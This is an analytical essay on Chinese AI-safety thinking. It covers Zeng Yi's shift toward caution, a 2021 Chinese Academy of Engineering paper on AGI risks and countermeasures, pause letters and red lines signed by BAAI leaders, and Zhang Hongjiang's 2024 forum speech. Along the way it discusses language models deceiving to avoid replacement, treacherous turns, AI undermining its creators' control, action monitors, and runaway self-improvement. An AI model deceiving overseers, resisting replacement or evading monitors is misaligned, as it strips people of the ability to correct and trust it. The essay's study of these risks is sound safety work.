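By January 2026 Zeng was emphasizing caution more. In the People's Daily interview that China Daily later excerpted in English, he called failed alignment (a mismatch between a machine's goals and human values) and loss of control the core risks of superintelligence. He now described AGI as a tool and compared only superintelligence to life. He was also alarmed by research in which language models used deception to avoid being replaced, although he had written in his 2023 symbiosis principles that AGI should protect its own existence within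 the law. He still hoped that a superintelligence would develop empathy on its own, but said, in China Daily's translation, that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety. This comes closer to a duty to stop than anything in the BAAI code, though he did not say under what conditions developers should stop altogether.

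## The 2021 paper on security risks from AGI

The Beijing AI Principles called for research on the risks of AGI without describing any. Two years later, Huang Tiejun and six co-authors described several in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They submitted the seven-page paper on 7 April 2021, and it appeared online on 1 June in *Strategic Study of CAE*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Huang is the sixth author, and Gao Wen, a senior computer scientist at Peking University, is the last. Huang was running BAAI at the time, but the journal lists them under the university's computer science department and does not mention BAAI. The paper is therefore a statement by one of BAAI's leaders, not by the academy.

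The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through an advisory project on AI *anquan* and on making AI *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), a stock phrase for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. The intended readers were therefore probably people who advise on national technology policy, which may be why the paper covers subjects from the theory of deep learning to the training of entrepreneurs.

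The newsletter Logogram has published a detailed criticism of the paper in English. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Karson Elmgren as Logogram's writer. He has worked with RAND, CSET and OpenAI, according to AI Frontiers' *Karson Elmgren*. Elmgren considers the paper one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, but he finds it meandering and perhaps confused.

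The paper was early, but others had already raised the dangers of advanced AI. In August 2020 Wang Yanyu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the dangers of strong AI in *人工智能风险研究* and argued that existing governance could do little to contain them. The same year Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist, warned of machines that might harm people to defend their "right to survive", as quoted by Wasil and Durgin in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Still, Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to the safety of AGI.

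### What the paper means by AGI

Liu and colleagues defined AGI as a single system that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Conventional or "weak" AI needs a separate system for each kind, such as one program for chess and another for translation. They thought that improving the algorithms of weak AI would not be enough to reach AGI.

They also associated AGI with consciousness, values, a worldview and possibly biological instincts. They wrote that it need not look or think like a person, and might become a "machine with a soul". They expected it to run on a brain-like machine, using discoveries made about the brain over the following 20 years.

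A system could meet one part of this definition without meeting the other. Today's language models meet much of the first part, since a single network can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, but nobody has shown that they are conscious.

Chinese scientists disagreed about whether to pursue AGI at all, and the paper lists four of their opinions. Zhang Bo thought real AI was still far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben thought it would take decades and depended on unsolved mathematics. The computer scientist Zhou Zhihua wrote in 2018 that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI, and advised against working on it because of the dangers. The fourth opinion is Huang's own. In an essay published a month after Zhou's, he wrote that humanity should not settle for weak AI and that nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence.

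Liu and colleagues say that AGI research brings both danger and opportunity, and conclude that researchers need safeguards and a code of conduct. They do not answer Zhou, but if AGI is as dangerous as they later claim, they should address the option of not building it.

### Three sources of risk

If people can't see how a model reaches its answers, they can't be sure that nothing has interfered with it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical system running on a brain-like machine. Doctors could estimate from statistics how often its diagnoses are right, but they wouldn't know which facts about a patient had led to a particular diagnosis. A pattern of noise might change the result without anyone noticing, and an attacker could exploit this weakness.

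Algorithms and hardware can also fail in more ordinary ways. A European rocket launch failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold. In the Wall Street "flash crash", trading software relied on a false assumption and set wildly wrong prices. Liu and colleagues put the loss at over a trillion dollars, though the market recovered most of it the same day. They also expected hackers to attack AGI once people used it widely, and expected those attacks to leak data or threaten public safety.

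The third source of risk is "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. Engineers would build a starting agent and give it rules for evolving. They could control that agent well, but AGI could write its own rules, perhaps far more efficiently than people could. Each round of self-improvement would make the next one faster, until the system was far beyond human understanding.

This argument does not depend on consciousness. A program could redesign itself without feeling anything, much as a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) can already compile a faster version of itself. In discussing consciousness itself, Liu and colleagues predict that AGI would share information with other machines, gradually take over human activities, and leave lawyers unsure whether it was a person or property. None of these large changes would by itself mean that people could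 no longer stop the machine.

Elmgren notes that the three sources roughly match an English-language division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means people can understand a running system and intervene in it. Robustness means a system keeps working safely when conditions change or someone attacks it. Specification concerns whether the aims people give a system are the ones they want it to pursue.

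| Source of risk in the paper | Main examples | Nearest English term | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that people cannot interpret | Unexplained diagnosis; disruptive noise | Assurance | Partial, since noise is a robustness problem |
| Unreliable algorithms and hardware | Lost rocket; flash crash; hackers | Robustness | Good |
| Autonomous consciousness that people cannot control | Self-improvement; unclear legal status | Specification | Poor |

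The match with specification is poor because even a very simple machine can have the wrong aim. Liu and colleagues give the example of an AI with the goal of keeping people smiling, which might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. It would need neither consciousness nor self-improvement to do this, yet the paper puts the example under defences rather than sources of risk.

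Shah and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide AGI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The 2021 paper touches on all four, with hackers as an example of misuse, a disobedient superintelligence as misalignment, the rocket as a mistake, and an arms race as a structural risk. The newer division is probably more useful for deciding what to do, because stopping a hacker takes different measures from correcting a design fault.

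### Two meanings of "consciousness"

Elmgren's most serious objection is that the paper uses "consciousness" in two senses. Some passages link it to a dangerous ability to evade human control. In a passage on how to build AGI, it seems to mean whatever lets people learn quickly from a few examples, and the authors want AGI to have it.

The Chinese text uses the same term, *zizhu yishi* ("autonomous consciousness"), for both the source of risk and the research goal, so the confusion does not come from the translation. The authors put the term in quotation marks when they describe the goal, so they may have meant it loosely there. But they never explain how what they recommend that researchers produce differs from what they warn about.

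More recent work on loss of control does not use the word. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the danger to AI agents that plan, act and pursue goals by themselves, and to the methods developers use to train them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as separate from intelligence and argues that regulators should measure it directly, though it acknowledges that they lack the tools.

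Most of the 2021 argument still holds if "autonomous consciousness" means agency of this kind. A machine that pursues a goal for months, recognises when people are testing it and plans around them is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Elmgren suggests that the authors meant something like this, and he reads Zhang Bo's warnings about "subjective consciousness" in much the same way.

Agency can't simply replace consciousness in the paper's discussion of legal status, though, because that status may depend on whether a machine is conscious. Reading consciousness as agency also means the danger could arise before anyone builds a brain-like machine, since developers already sell programs that plan and act.

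### Assessing a research agent

Liu and colleagues propose assessing the risks of AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. BAAI's research agent AREX is a reasonable system to try this on.

They describe the growth of computers' capabilities with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human abilities form a landscape in which height shows how hard each task is for a computer, and a rising sea covers the tasks that computers can already do. The sea reaches a critical point when computers can design intelligence by themselves. Computers then take over the design of algorithms from people, and progress jumps.

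The paper gives an assessor no way to measure how close AREX is to the critical point. AREX helps with research, some of which may be about AI. Suppose it proposes an experiment that leads to a better language model, and a scientist approves it. AREX has not designed intelligence by itself. This is much less clear if the scientist approves every proposal without reading it, and the paper has no rule for deciding such cases.

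Under motivation, the paper mostly raises questions for society, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons and how to share the gains from AI fairly. Liu and colleagues are more specific about a machine that surpasses people in every respect and is conscious as they are, writing that nobody could easily tell whether it would keep obeying orders. They call this the "treacherous turn", a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They see no need to worry that AI will harm people while it is weak and people can control it.

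By this standard, AREX passes without inspection because it is plainly not better than people at everything. But if its training had rewarded it for positive findings and it had started to invent data, it would be pursuing an aim its makers never intended, despite being weaker than a human scientist and presumably not conscious.

The advice not to worry about weak AI also misses Bostrom's main point, which is that a machine with bad aims might behave well while it is weak because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. If so, people could catch it only while it is still weak.

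The section on behaviour is closer to Bostrom's view. Liu and colleagues compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and a worker he can't fully watch. AGI could work out its own strategies from what it knew, so people could not predict its later reliability from its conduct in early tests. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, Bostrom reached the same view and therefore turned to other methods of control.

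Tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe. A single invented result from AREX would be enough to show a fault. If AREX reported its results honestly in a thousand tests, an assessor would know how this version behaves in tests, but much less about how a more capable successor would behave.

The argument about behavioural methods is strongest for systems that can tell when people are watching, and weaker for simpler ones. Engineers certify aircraft largely by testing them, but an aircraft can't recognise a test flight and behave better during it. Liu and colleagues say only that behavioural methods "may" fail, which seems about right. The criticism weakens this part of the paper least, because it doesn't depend on consciousness.

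### Defences at the research stage

The first defence proposed in the paper is to understand AGI better, starting with a design based on the human brain. This conflicts with the paper's own example of a model that nobody can interpret, a medical system on a brain-like machine. Huang prefers to copy the brain before understanding it, which would not solve this problem, and in 2026 he was still saying that understanding the principles need not come first.

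They also recommend meta-learning, in which a system uses its experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones. They think that imitating human learning with mathematics would make models easier to interpret. Elmgren guesses that they expected a single shared way of learning to be easier to study than many separate ones. He replies that researchers are very far from interpreting any significant mechanism in a deep-learning system, and that a mechanism for learning in general might be more abstract and so even harder to interpret. He seems to be right, and there is no evidence against him in the paper. In the conclusion, they also call for AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative where privacy is concerned, which fits poorly with recommending a system meant to learn how to learn.

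Their proposal to study deep learning mathematically is much sounder. This would mean examining what each part of a network does and how the network handles cases it has not seen. Elmgren compares these ideas to mechanistic interpretability, the English-language research aimed at explaining models through their internal workings.

The second defence concerns values. Liu and colleagues imagine one network that holds an AGI's values and another that chooses its actions. They admit that engineers would struggle to restrict the first network's reasoning, so they propose explicit rules on the second network to check every action. A separate monitor would watch the actions over time and interrupt the AGI if they showed bad values.

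The monitor matters because actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An agent might order ten ordinary chemicals separately without breaking any rule, and only someone who saw the whole list would realise what they make when combined. The monitor is probably the paper's most practical proposal, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the machine's reasoning. Elmgren sees a resemblance to AI control, a line of research on how to use AI safely without trusting it. But the monitor has to recognise harm, and if AGI were as far beyond human understanding as the authors expect, it might find a harmful plan that neither the monitor nor its designers could recognise.

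The third defence is standardisation, much of which has little to do with safety. The paper proposes standard building blocks for neural networks and standard training methods, mainly so that hardware can run them faster and engineers can move models between machines more easily. If AGI is dangerous, helping developers train it faster could increase the danger.

Liu and colleagues also want standards for safety itself, and write that a safety guarantee is a necessary condition for putting AGI to use. The 2019 Principles contain no such condition. Liu and colleagues do not say what the guarantee should contain or who should check it. The condition also applies only to use, so a company could train a system before seeking a guarantee, even though a dangerous system might escape during testing.

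### Defences at the application stage

Some of the defences at this stage are for today's AI. The paper recommends better detection of fake videos, protection against malicious third-party components, and more care with software that people's lives depend on. It mentions an aircraft accident in which the autopilot was faulty and the crew could not switch to manual control.

For superintelligence, the authors want people to choose the machine's motives in advance, so that it has no wish to harm them. They take four methods from Bostrom, which *Superintelligence 14*, another summary from the same reading group, also sets out:

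- **Direct specification:** people write down rules or desired outcomes.
- **Domesticity:** the machine wants to keep its activities within narrow limits.
- **Augmentation:** engineers start with a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent.
- **Indirect normativity:** people give the machine a procedure for working out what it should do.

Liu and colleagues are good at finding faults in these methods. They point out that a rule against harming humans needs definitions of "harm" and "human", and has to work the first time in situations nobody has foreseen. They add that an augmented mind might lose its good motives as it became more intelligent. But they do not choose a method or take up Bostrom's suggestion to look for the best combination.

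They also put the choice of motives under "application", which sounds late. According to a summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom insisted that people must have controls in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to control it afterwards. The paper does use the words "in advance", so the heading is probably just misleading.

Since no list of rules could cover every situation, they suggest giving AGI human values. Evolutionary algorithms might do this by generating rules at random, scoring them, and keeping the best. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might let it accumulate values as it solves problems. In the next paragraph, they say that imitating how humans acquired their values would be very difficult, and possible only in a simulation of a whole brain. Elmgren objects that they seem to propose a method and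 then immediately call it extremely difficult.

This is only partly fair. *Superintelligence 20*, another summary from the group, lists evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning and human-like acquisition of values as separate methods. The Chinese text describes reproducing the human process as very difficult, but does not say this about scoring random rules. It also says only that evolutionary algorithms "may be" one feasible route, while the English version that Elmgren quotes calls them a "feasible route". So the paper probably does not contradict itself, but it distinguishes the methods so poorly that a reader can hardly tell.

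Evolving values has a worse problem, which the paper does not mention. Somebody has to write the function that scores the rules, with high scores for good values and low scores for bad ones. Writing that function would already involve much of the work that evolution was supposed to do.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. He argues that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, so its makers could tell it to avoid anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would seriously have disapproved of. Language models have since made it more plausible that a machine could have this understanding, because they can describe what people disapprove of without a table of rules. But the hard part is making the machine act on what it knows, just as a con artist can understand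 honesty very well and still deceive people. Davis's instruction works only if the machine is already disposed to follow it.

Finally, Liu and colleagues propose that humanity pool its scientific strength to advance AGI research and share the results, and that China train more AGI specialists, managers and entrepreneurs. These measures would help people build AGI at least as much as they would help make it safe.

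### The default result of an intelligence explosion

The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" only in its conclusion. The term means rapid self-improvement that leaves a machine far more intelligent than people. The paper states that if AI reaches a level at which such an explosion begins, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in the translation that Wasil and Durgin quote. They attribute the sentence to scientists at Peking University, so their readers would not know that the head of BAAI was a co-author of the paper.

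The original Chinese, *moren houguo biran shi zaocheng quedingxing zainan*, is even more emphatic than the translation. It means roughly that the default consequence is necessarily to cause certain disaster. The authors predict disaster, not extinction, if an intelligence explosion occurs, and they do not say how likely one is.

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reads Bostrom as claiming that existential catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome. This claim relies on several premises. One is that a superintelligence could take control of the earth's resources, including people. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a highly intelligent machine might have worthless or terrible goals. Liu and colleagues state neither premise, yet they treat disaster as certain unless people prevent it.

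With these premises added, the paper supports the more modest conclusion that disaster is a serious possibility, though not a certainty. A machine that redesigns itself could surpass its overseers. People could not read its aims from its internal workings or infer them from good behaviour in tests, and its intelligence would not guarantee that the aims were good. If they were bad and the machine had enough power, people could not correct it. But the aims might be harmless even if nobody could check them. Self-improvement might also be slow if every round needed new chips and long experiments, which would give people time to notice a fault.

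After predicting disaster by default, Liu and colleagues call for people to design a controlled intelligence explosion rather than asking developers to avoid one. The initial conditions should lead to the result people want or at least one they can accept. This closely follows the publisher's description of Bostrom's book, where the question is how to "engineer initial conditions" and achieve a "controlled detonation". They don't discuss limiting self-improvement, which would be a more obvious precaution, or Zhou's advice against working on strong AI, which would go further still. The conditions people set at the start might not last, because AGI could, by the paper's own account, rewrite the rules by which it evolves.

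## Open letters, and Huang Tiejun's move from a pause to stronger defences

In their 2021 paper, Huang and his co-authors did not ask anyone to slow down. In 2023 Huang apparently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He and other BAAI leaders then signed joint statements with foreign scientists, one of which went further than the letter. By mid-2025 Huang was saying that people should build stronger defences rather than hold AI back.

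### Who signed what

Huang probably signed the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), but Logogram is the only known source that says he did. When Wenhui Daily covered the letter that May, the only Chinese signer it named was Zeng Yi, though it did not set out to list them all. Finding Huang's name among the more than 31,000 signatures would not be quite conclusive, because visitors can add their own names and the institute gives an address for people listed by mistake. Huang's own remarks are better evidence. In 2025 he said the letter had a large effect, and by Logogram's account he showed no sign of regretting his support for a pause.

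The one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out at the end of May 2023. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names Zeng and two Tsinghua scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, among more than 370 signers. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that issued the statement, also lists Jianyi Zhang, a professor in Beijing, so TechNode's count of three Chinese researchers was not final.

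The record is clearer for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the signers at each of the first three meetings and their posts. In the table, "not found" means that the person is not on those lists or, for the extinction statement, not among the Chinese signers TechNode named at the launch. "Unconfirmed" means that it is unclear whether the person signed.

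| Text | Huang Tiejun | Zhang Hongjiang | Wang Zhongyuan | Zeng Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Signed, according to Logogram; BAAI director | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Signed; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Signed; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Oxford dialogue, October 2023 | Not found | Signed; BAAI founding chairman | Not found | Signed; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
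| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Signed; BAAI chairman | Signed; BAAI founding chairman | Signed; BAAI director | Signed; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | Not found | Signed; BAAI founding chairman | Signed; BAAI director | Signed; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 2025 calls for red lines and against superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
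| Joint statements and letters of 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Wang had been BAAI's director for about a month when he signed the Beijing statement alongside his predecessor and the founding chairman. They signed as individuals, but because all three signed, the statement is probably the best evidence of what the academy's leadership was willing to endorse. Zeng's signatures are not evidence of this, because he signed with his titles at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tang Jie signed only the Venice statement, as chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

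The best-known signers of 2026 come from outside BAAI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who met in April. Nolan's *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. The signers Nolan names work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The letter was addressed to the US government, so BAAI's leaders had little reason to sign it.

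### What a signature commits someone to

The extinction statement commits a signer to very little, because it only calls for the world to treat the risk as a priority. A laboratory director could sign it and then start training a larger model without contradicting himself. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed it.

The pause letter is much more demanding. Its signers called on every laboratory to stop for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how well developers followed them. The signers added that they did not want to stop AI development in general.

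They did not say how to measure "more powerful". A limit on computing power would have been easier to enforce, since laboratories often can't tell how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

BAAI was probably not training anything that could outperform GPT-4 in early 2023, so it could have kept working, and even caught up, while OpenAI paused. Huang may still have been sincere, but his signature is weaker evidence of concern than one from someone at OpenAI would have been. Signers also did not necessarily agree with the whole letter. According to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, one Chinese signer disagreed with parts of it and hoped it would lead big companies to coordinate their work on large language models.

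In Beijing in March 2024, Huang, Zhang and Wang signed a set of red lines that were stricter than a six-month pause. They and the other signers wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. The red lines have no end date, whereas a six-month pause ends on schedule whatever developers have learned by then. They also apply to what a system can do, whether or not it outperforms the market leader, so a laboratory that was behind GPT-4 could still cross one. Of the texts BAAI's leaders are known to have signed, this one is the most likely to restrict BAAI.

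The other two dialogues produced less specific statements. The Oxford signers called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. The Venice signers described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and funding for research into verifying those guarantees.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and the public strongly supports doing so. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell says this is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading is generous, because the statement uses the word "prohibition". But a signer could still build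 anything weaker than superintelligence.

The 2026 letter calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing AI down later, if necessary. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signers are especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control, which is much like the runaway self-improvement in the 2021 paper.

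### Zeng's reasons for a pause

In an interview that the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily printed on 12 May 2023, Zeng explained why he had signed the pause letter. His main reason was that nobody was prepared. Companies were all building large models, he said, but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought they had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He said a pause would give people time to deal with some of the risks and think before they went on.

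Zeng did not think six months would be enough, but he called it a trial period that would be much better than no preparation. A short pause could still be useful if it showed that competing laboratories were able to stop together. However, Zeng gave no test for when they should start again. If the safety rules were only half finished after six months, the letter's signers could have pointed to its words "at least" and asked for more time, but companies could fairly have replied that they had already waited.

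Zeng mostly described current harms. He said that AI had made it easy to fabricate information, which was destroying trust, and that people were using AI to replace human decision-makers although a program can't be responsible for anything. If a bank refuses someone a loan on a language model's advice and nobody at the bank will answer for the decision, the customer has no one to hold to account. Zeng also said that the threat from AI was as important as climate change and perhaps more urgent. He did not mention extinction in the interview, but he wrote about it in the Global Times three weeks later.

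A pause in training would have done little about these harms, because people could have kept using GPT-4 to fabricate information. Zeng's examples support rules on the use of AI at least as well as they support a pause. His better argument for a pause was that every advance in the technology needs a matching advance in safety. If safety is behind, pausing development is one way to let it catch up.

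Zeng's centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, noted in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) that nobody had yet made a focused study of Chinese attitudes to the letter, and set out to survey them. Not everyone who shared Zeng's fears wanted a pause. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, called the idea of stopping AI development too naive, Wenhui Daily reported on the same page as the interview.

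### Sudden risks and gradual ones

Huang's own comments from 2023 to 2025 are shorter and more general, at least in the phrases that Logogram translates. He divides risks into sudden ones, like the atomic bomb, and gradual ones, like fertiliser pollution, a distinction that is mostly about how people notice them. He puts the flood of low-quality text from language models in the gradual group.

Measuring gradual risks is more important than pausing AI training. Fertiliser, for example, improves each farmer's harvest, and nobody sees the pollution until someone tests the river. With AI text, someone would have to track how much of what people read comes from machines and how often it is wrong. A pause in training would not help much, since the models that produce the text already exist.

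The atomic bomb is a slightly misleading example of a sudden risk. It was first tested in a desert, and the rest of the world survived the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and could learn from them. If an AI permanently escaped human control, people might understand the danger at once but be unable to do anything about it. Huang's scheme has no separate category for this kind of disaster, although the extinction statement is about exactly that.

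Loss of control could also be gradual at first and then sudden. People might hand decisions to AI a few at a time, each for a sensible reason, and discover only in a crisis that they could not take them back. The best time to act would be during the gradual phase, but according to Huang, that is when people find a risk hardest to see.

### How much to invest in safety

Huang has said that people should put as much into dealing with AI's risks as into their enthusiasm for developing it, though he doubted that this was realistic. Logogram sees no sign that BAAI divides its own resources this way. If he meant money, a laboratory would spend as much on making its models safe as on making them more capable, so safety would get half of the total. Yao, Hinton and Bengio asked for a third. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reports that Zhang Hongjiang, speaking on a panel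 in Beijing, suggested 10 or 15 per cent.

Equal spending would not necessarily make safety advance as fast as capability. If finding a model's faults costs ten times as much as giving it new abilities, a laboratory that splits its money evenly will fall further behind on safety every year. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a rule about results instead. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a line at 45 degrees. But safety and capability have no common unit, so people could disagree about whether a laboratory was on the line.

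### Did the letter hold back GPT-5?

In mid-2025 Huang claimed that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the pause letter. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, almost two years before OpenAI announced the model in *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), dated 7 August 2025.

But the letter is a poor explanation for GPT-5's delay. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name, and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Logogram calls Huang's claim implausible and points to o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When GPT-5 arrived, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged that it was not a step change over OpenAI's other recent models. Customers therefore already had much of the progress since GPT-4, in models with other names. Logogram thinks OpenAI was slow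 to use the name "GPT-5" because it feared a small improvement would disappoint people.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true if the letter made OpenAI more cautious for a few months in 2023. But Wenhui Daily reported in May of that year that the company was unwilling to pause or slow down across the board and expected society to prepare itself instead. It would help Huang's case if evidence from inside OpenAI showed that the company postponed a training run because of the letter, but he is not known to have offered any.

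The claim also fits badly with what he said next. If an open letter with no legal force had held back the world's leading laboratory for two years, pauses would be easy to achieve and effective, and Huang should have wanted another one.

### The spear and the shield

The interviewer asked Huang whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety. The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun*, combines the words for "spear" and "shield", from an old story about a trader who boasted that his spear could pierce any shield and his shield could stop any spear. Huang replied that if people worry that a spear is too sharp, they should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear.

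Wenhui Daily had already used the image in May 2023, when it compared generative AI to a spear and the companies that test its safety to shields. It said there were not many shield companies in the world.

Logogram comments that a six-month pause may not dull the spear but is "certainly a break in the sharpening". If so, Huang can consistently support both a pause and stronger defences, because people can use the break to strengthen defences. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted this when they asked for safety rules. One of them, Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong, described a similar but smaller pause at his university, which was going to ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy. He stressed that it was not "banning this forever".

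According to Logogram, however, Huang went further and said the right approach was to accelerate defences rather than slow capabilities, which does conflict with asking for a pause. He may have thought a pause made sense in 2023 but not in 2025, perhaps because more companies would have had to agree to it. He is not known to have given a reason.

Zhang Bo has said that people can't make machines more intelligent and also have them obey completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, a laboratory can't simply do more work on both capability and safety, since some of the work that makes machines more capable also makes them harder to control.

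### When defence can keep up

Defence is easiest when defenders learn of a weakness first and can repair it quickly. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that a hospital uses for patient records. The software company writes a repair in two days, but the hospital needs three weeks to install it because it has to check that its other equipment still works. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals have about three weeks to attack. If someone delays the criminals' access until a month after the company and the hospital get the model, the same repair can be installed in time.

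The scientists who met in London in April 2026 made a similar recommendation, published in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They want developers to give trusted defenders early access, and they want a legal agreement that requires testing and a delayed release for models above a certain level of hacking ability. They consider delay particularly important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. BAAI publishes many of its models for anyone to use, so it has less opportunity than most laboratories to build defences after a release.

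They did not think defences were keeping up. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and thought some damage was already likely because preparations were late. They were also worried about AI that helps people design dangerous viruses. Defences such as air filters, antiviral drugs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA exist, but they are at an early stage and much of the world lacks them. Fitting a million buildings with air filters would also take far longer than sending a software fix to a million computers, which a company can do overnight.

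Attacks can also take little effort. RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that Wenhui Daily counted among the shield companies, made one of Meta's image models fail by adding a small number of specially altered examples. RealAI was looking for faults so that people could fix them, but an attacker could have used the same method. A defender has to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs to find only one.

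Liang Zheng, a governance researcher at Tsinghua, was more optimistic in the same newspaper. He said carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and were still adding safety devices such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. Adding protections over time works well for frequent, limited harms, because engineers learn from each crash and most drivers survive to benefit. It works much less well for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, because the defences have to work the first time, against a threat nobody has yet faced.

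Huang's image of a spear and shield also assumes that someone is holding the spear, which is no longer true if people lose control of an AI system. At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, scientists warned that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Making such a system more capable also makes it better at getting past the defences against it.

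Defence is also harder if, as Huang remarked, AI runs thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a system could do about six months of full-time human work in the hour a supervisor takes to decide whether to switch it off. A defence that waits for a human decision would be far too slow, so people would need other AI systems to do the guarding. Those systems would have to be nearly as capable as the one they guard, and people would need some way of knowing that the guards were safe. A developer could reduce this danger by not training the faster system until the guard was ready and outsiders had tested it, which would also be a pause, but one that ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date.

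## Zhang Hongjiang's 2024 speech at the China Development Forum

On 24 March 2024, about two weeks after he signed the Beijing red lines, Zhang Hongjiang told Chinese officials and foreign executives at a government forum that AI might lead to human extinction. Most of his speech was about how fast AI was improving and what people would gain from it. His warning depends on the same rapid improvement, so it is hard to judge without the optimistic part of the speech.

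### A state forum with foreign guests

The Development Research Centre of the State Council, which does policy research for China's central government, hosts the forum every year. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Introduction to China Development Forum 2024* (2024), it is the first major state-level conference after the national legislature's annual session and serves the decision-making of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech in 2024. The guests included the chief executives of Apple, Pfizer and Siemens, and the organisers hoped to answer foreign companies' concerns about the Chinese economy. Human extinction is an odd subject for an event meant to reassure such guests, though a speaker may want to sound responsible in front of them.

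Zhang spoke in the afternoon session on AI development and governance, which a vice-minister of science and technology had opened. He spoke alone, between two panels. The organisers listed him as "Founder and Founding Chairman" of BAAI, so the speech counts as a statement by one of its leaders.

### Which words are Zhang's

The published text is an edited summary in Chinese and English, not a transcript. Liu Changjie of China Development Press wrote the Chinese version, and two other people checked it. In it, Liu attributes four sets of claims to Zhang: that large models will do far more than make videos, that they can give robots a brain, that they amount to a new operating system, and that AI has begun a fourth technological revolution but may also cause a catastrophe.

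Liu attributes the extinction warning to Zhang by name. The closing paragraph begins "Zhang Hongjiang said" and includes both the warning of "global catastrophic consequences" that may put humanity in danger of extinction and the request for red lines. Liu does not name the speaker in the paragraphs on Hinton, the learning curves, lost jobs and self-improvement, but these remarks are presumably Zhang's too, since nobody else spoke in that slot. Liu may have shortened them or combined points that Zhang made separately, so a gap in the reasoning is not necessarily Zhang's fault.

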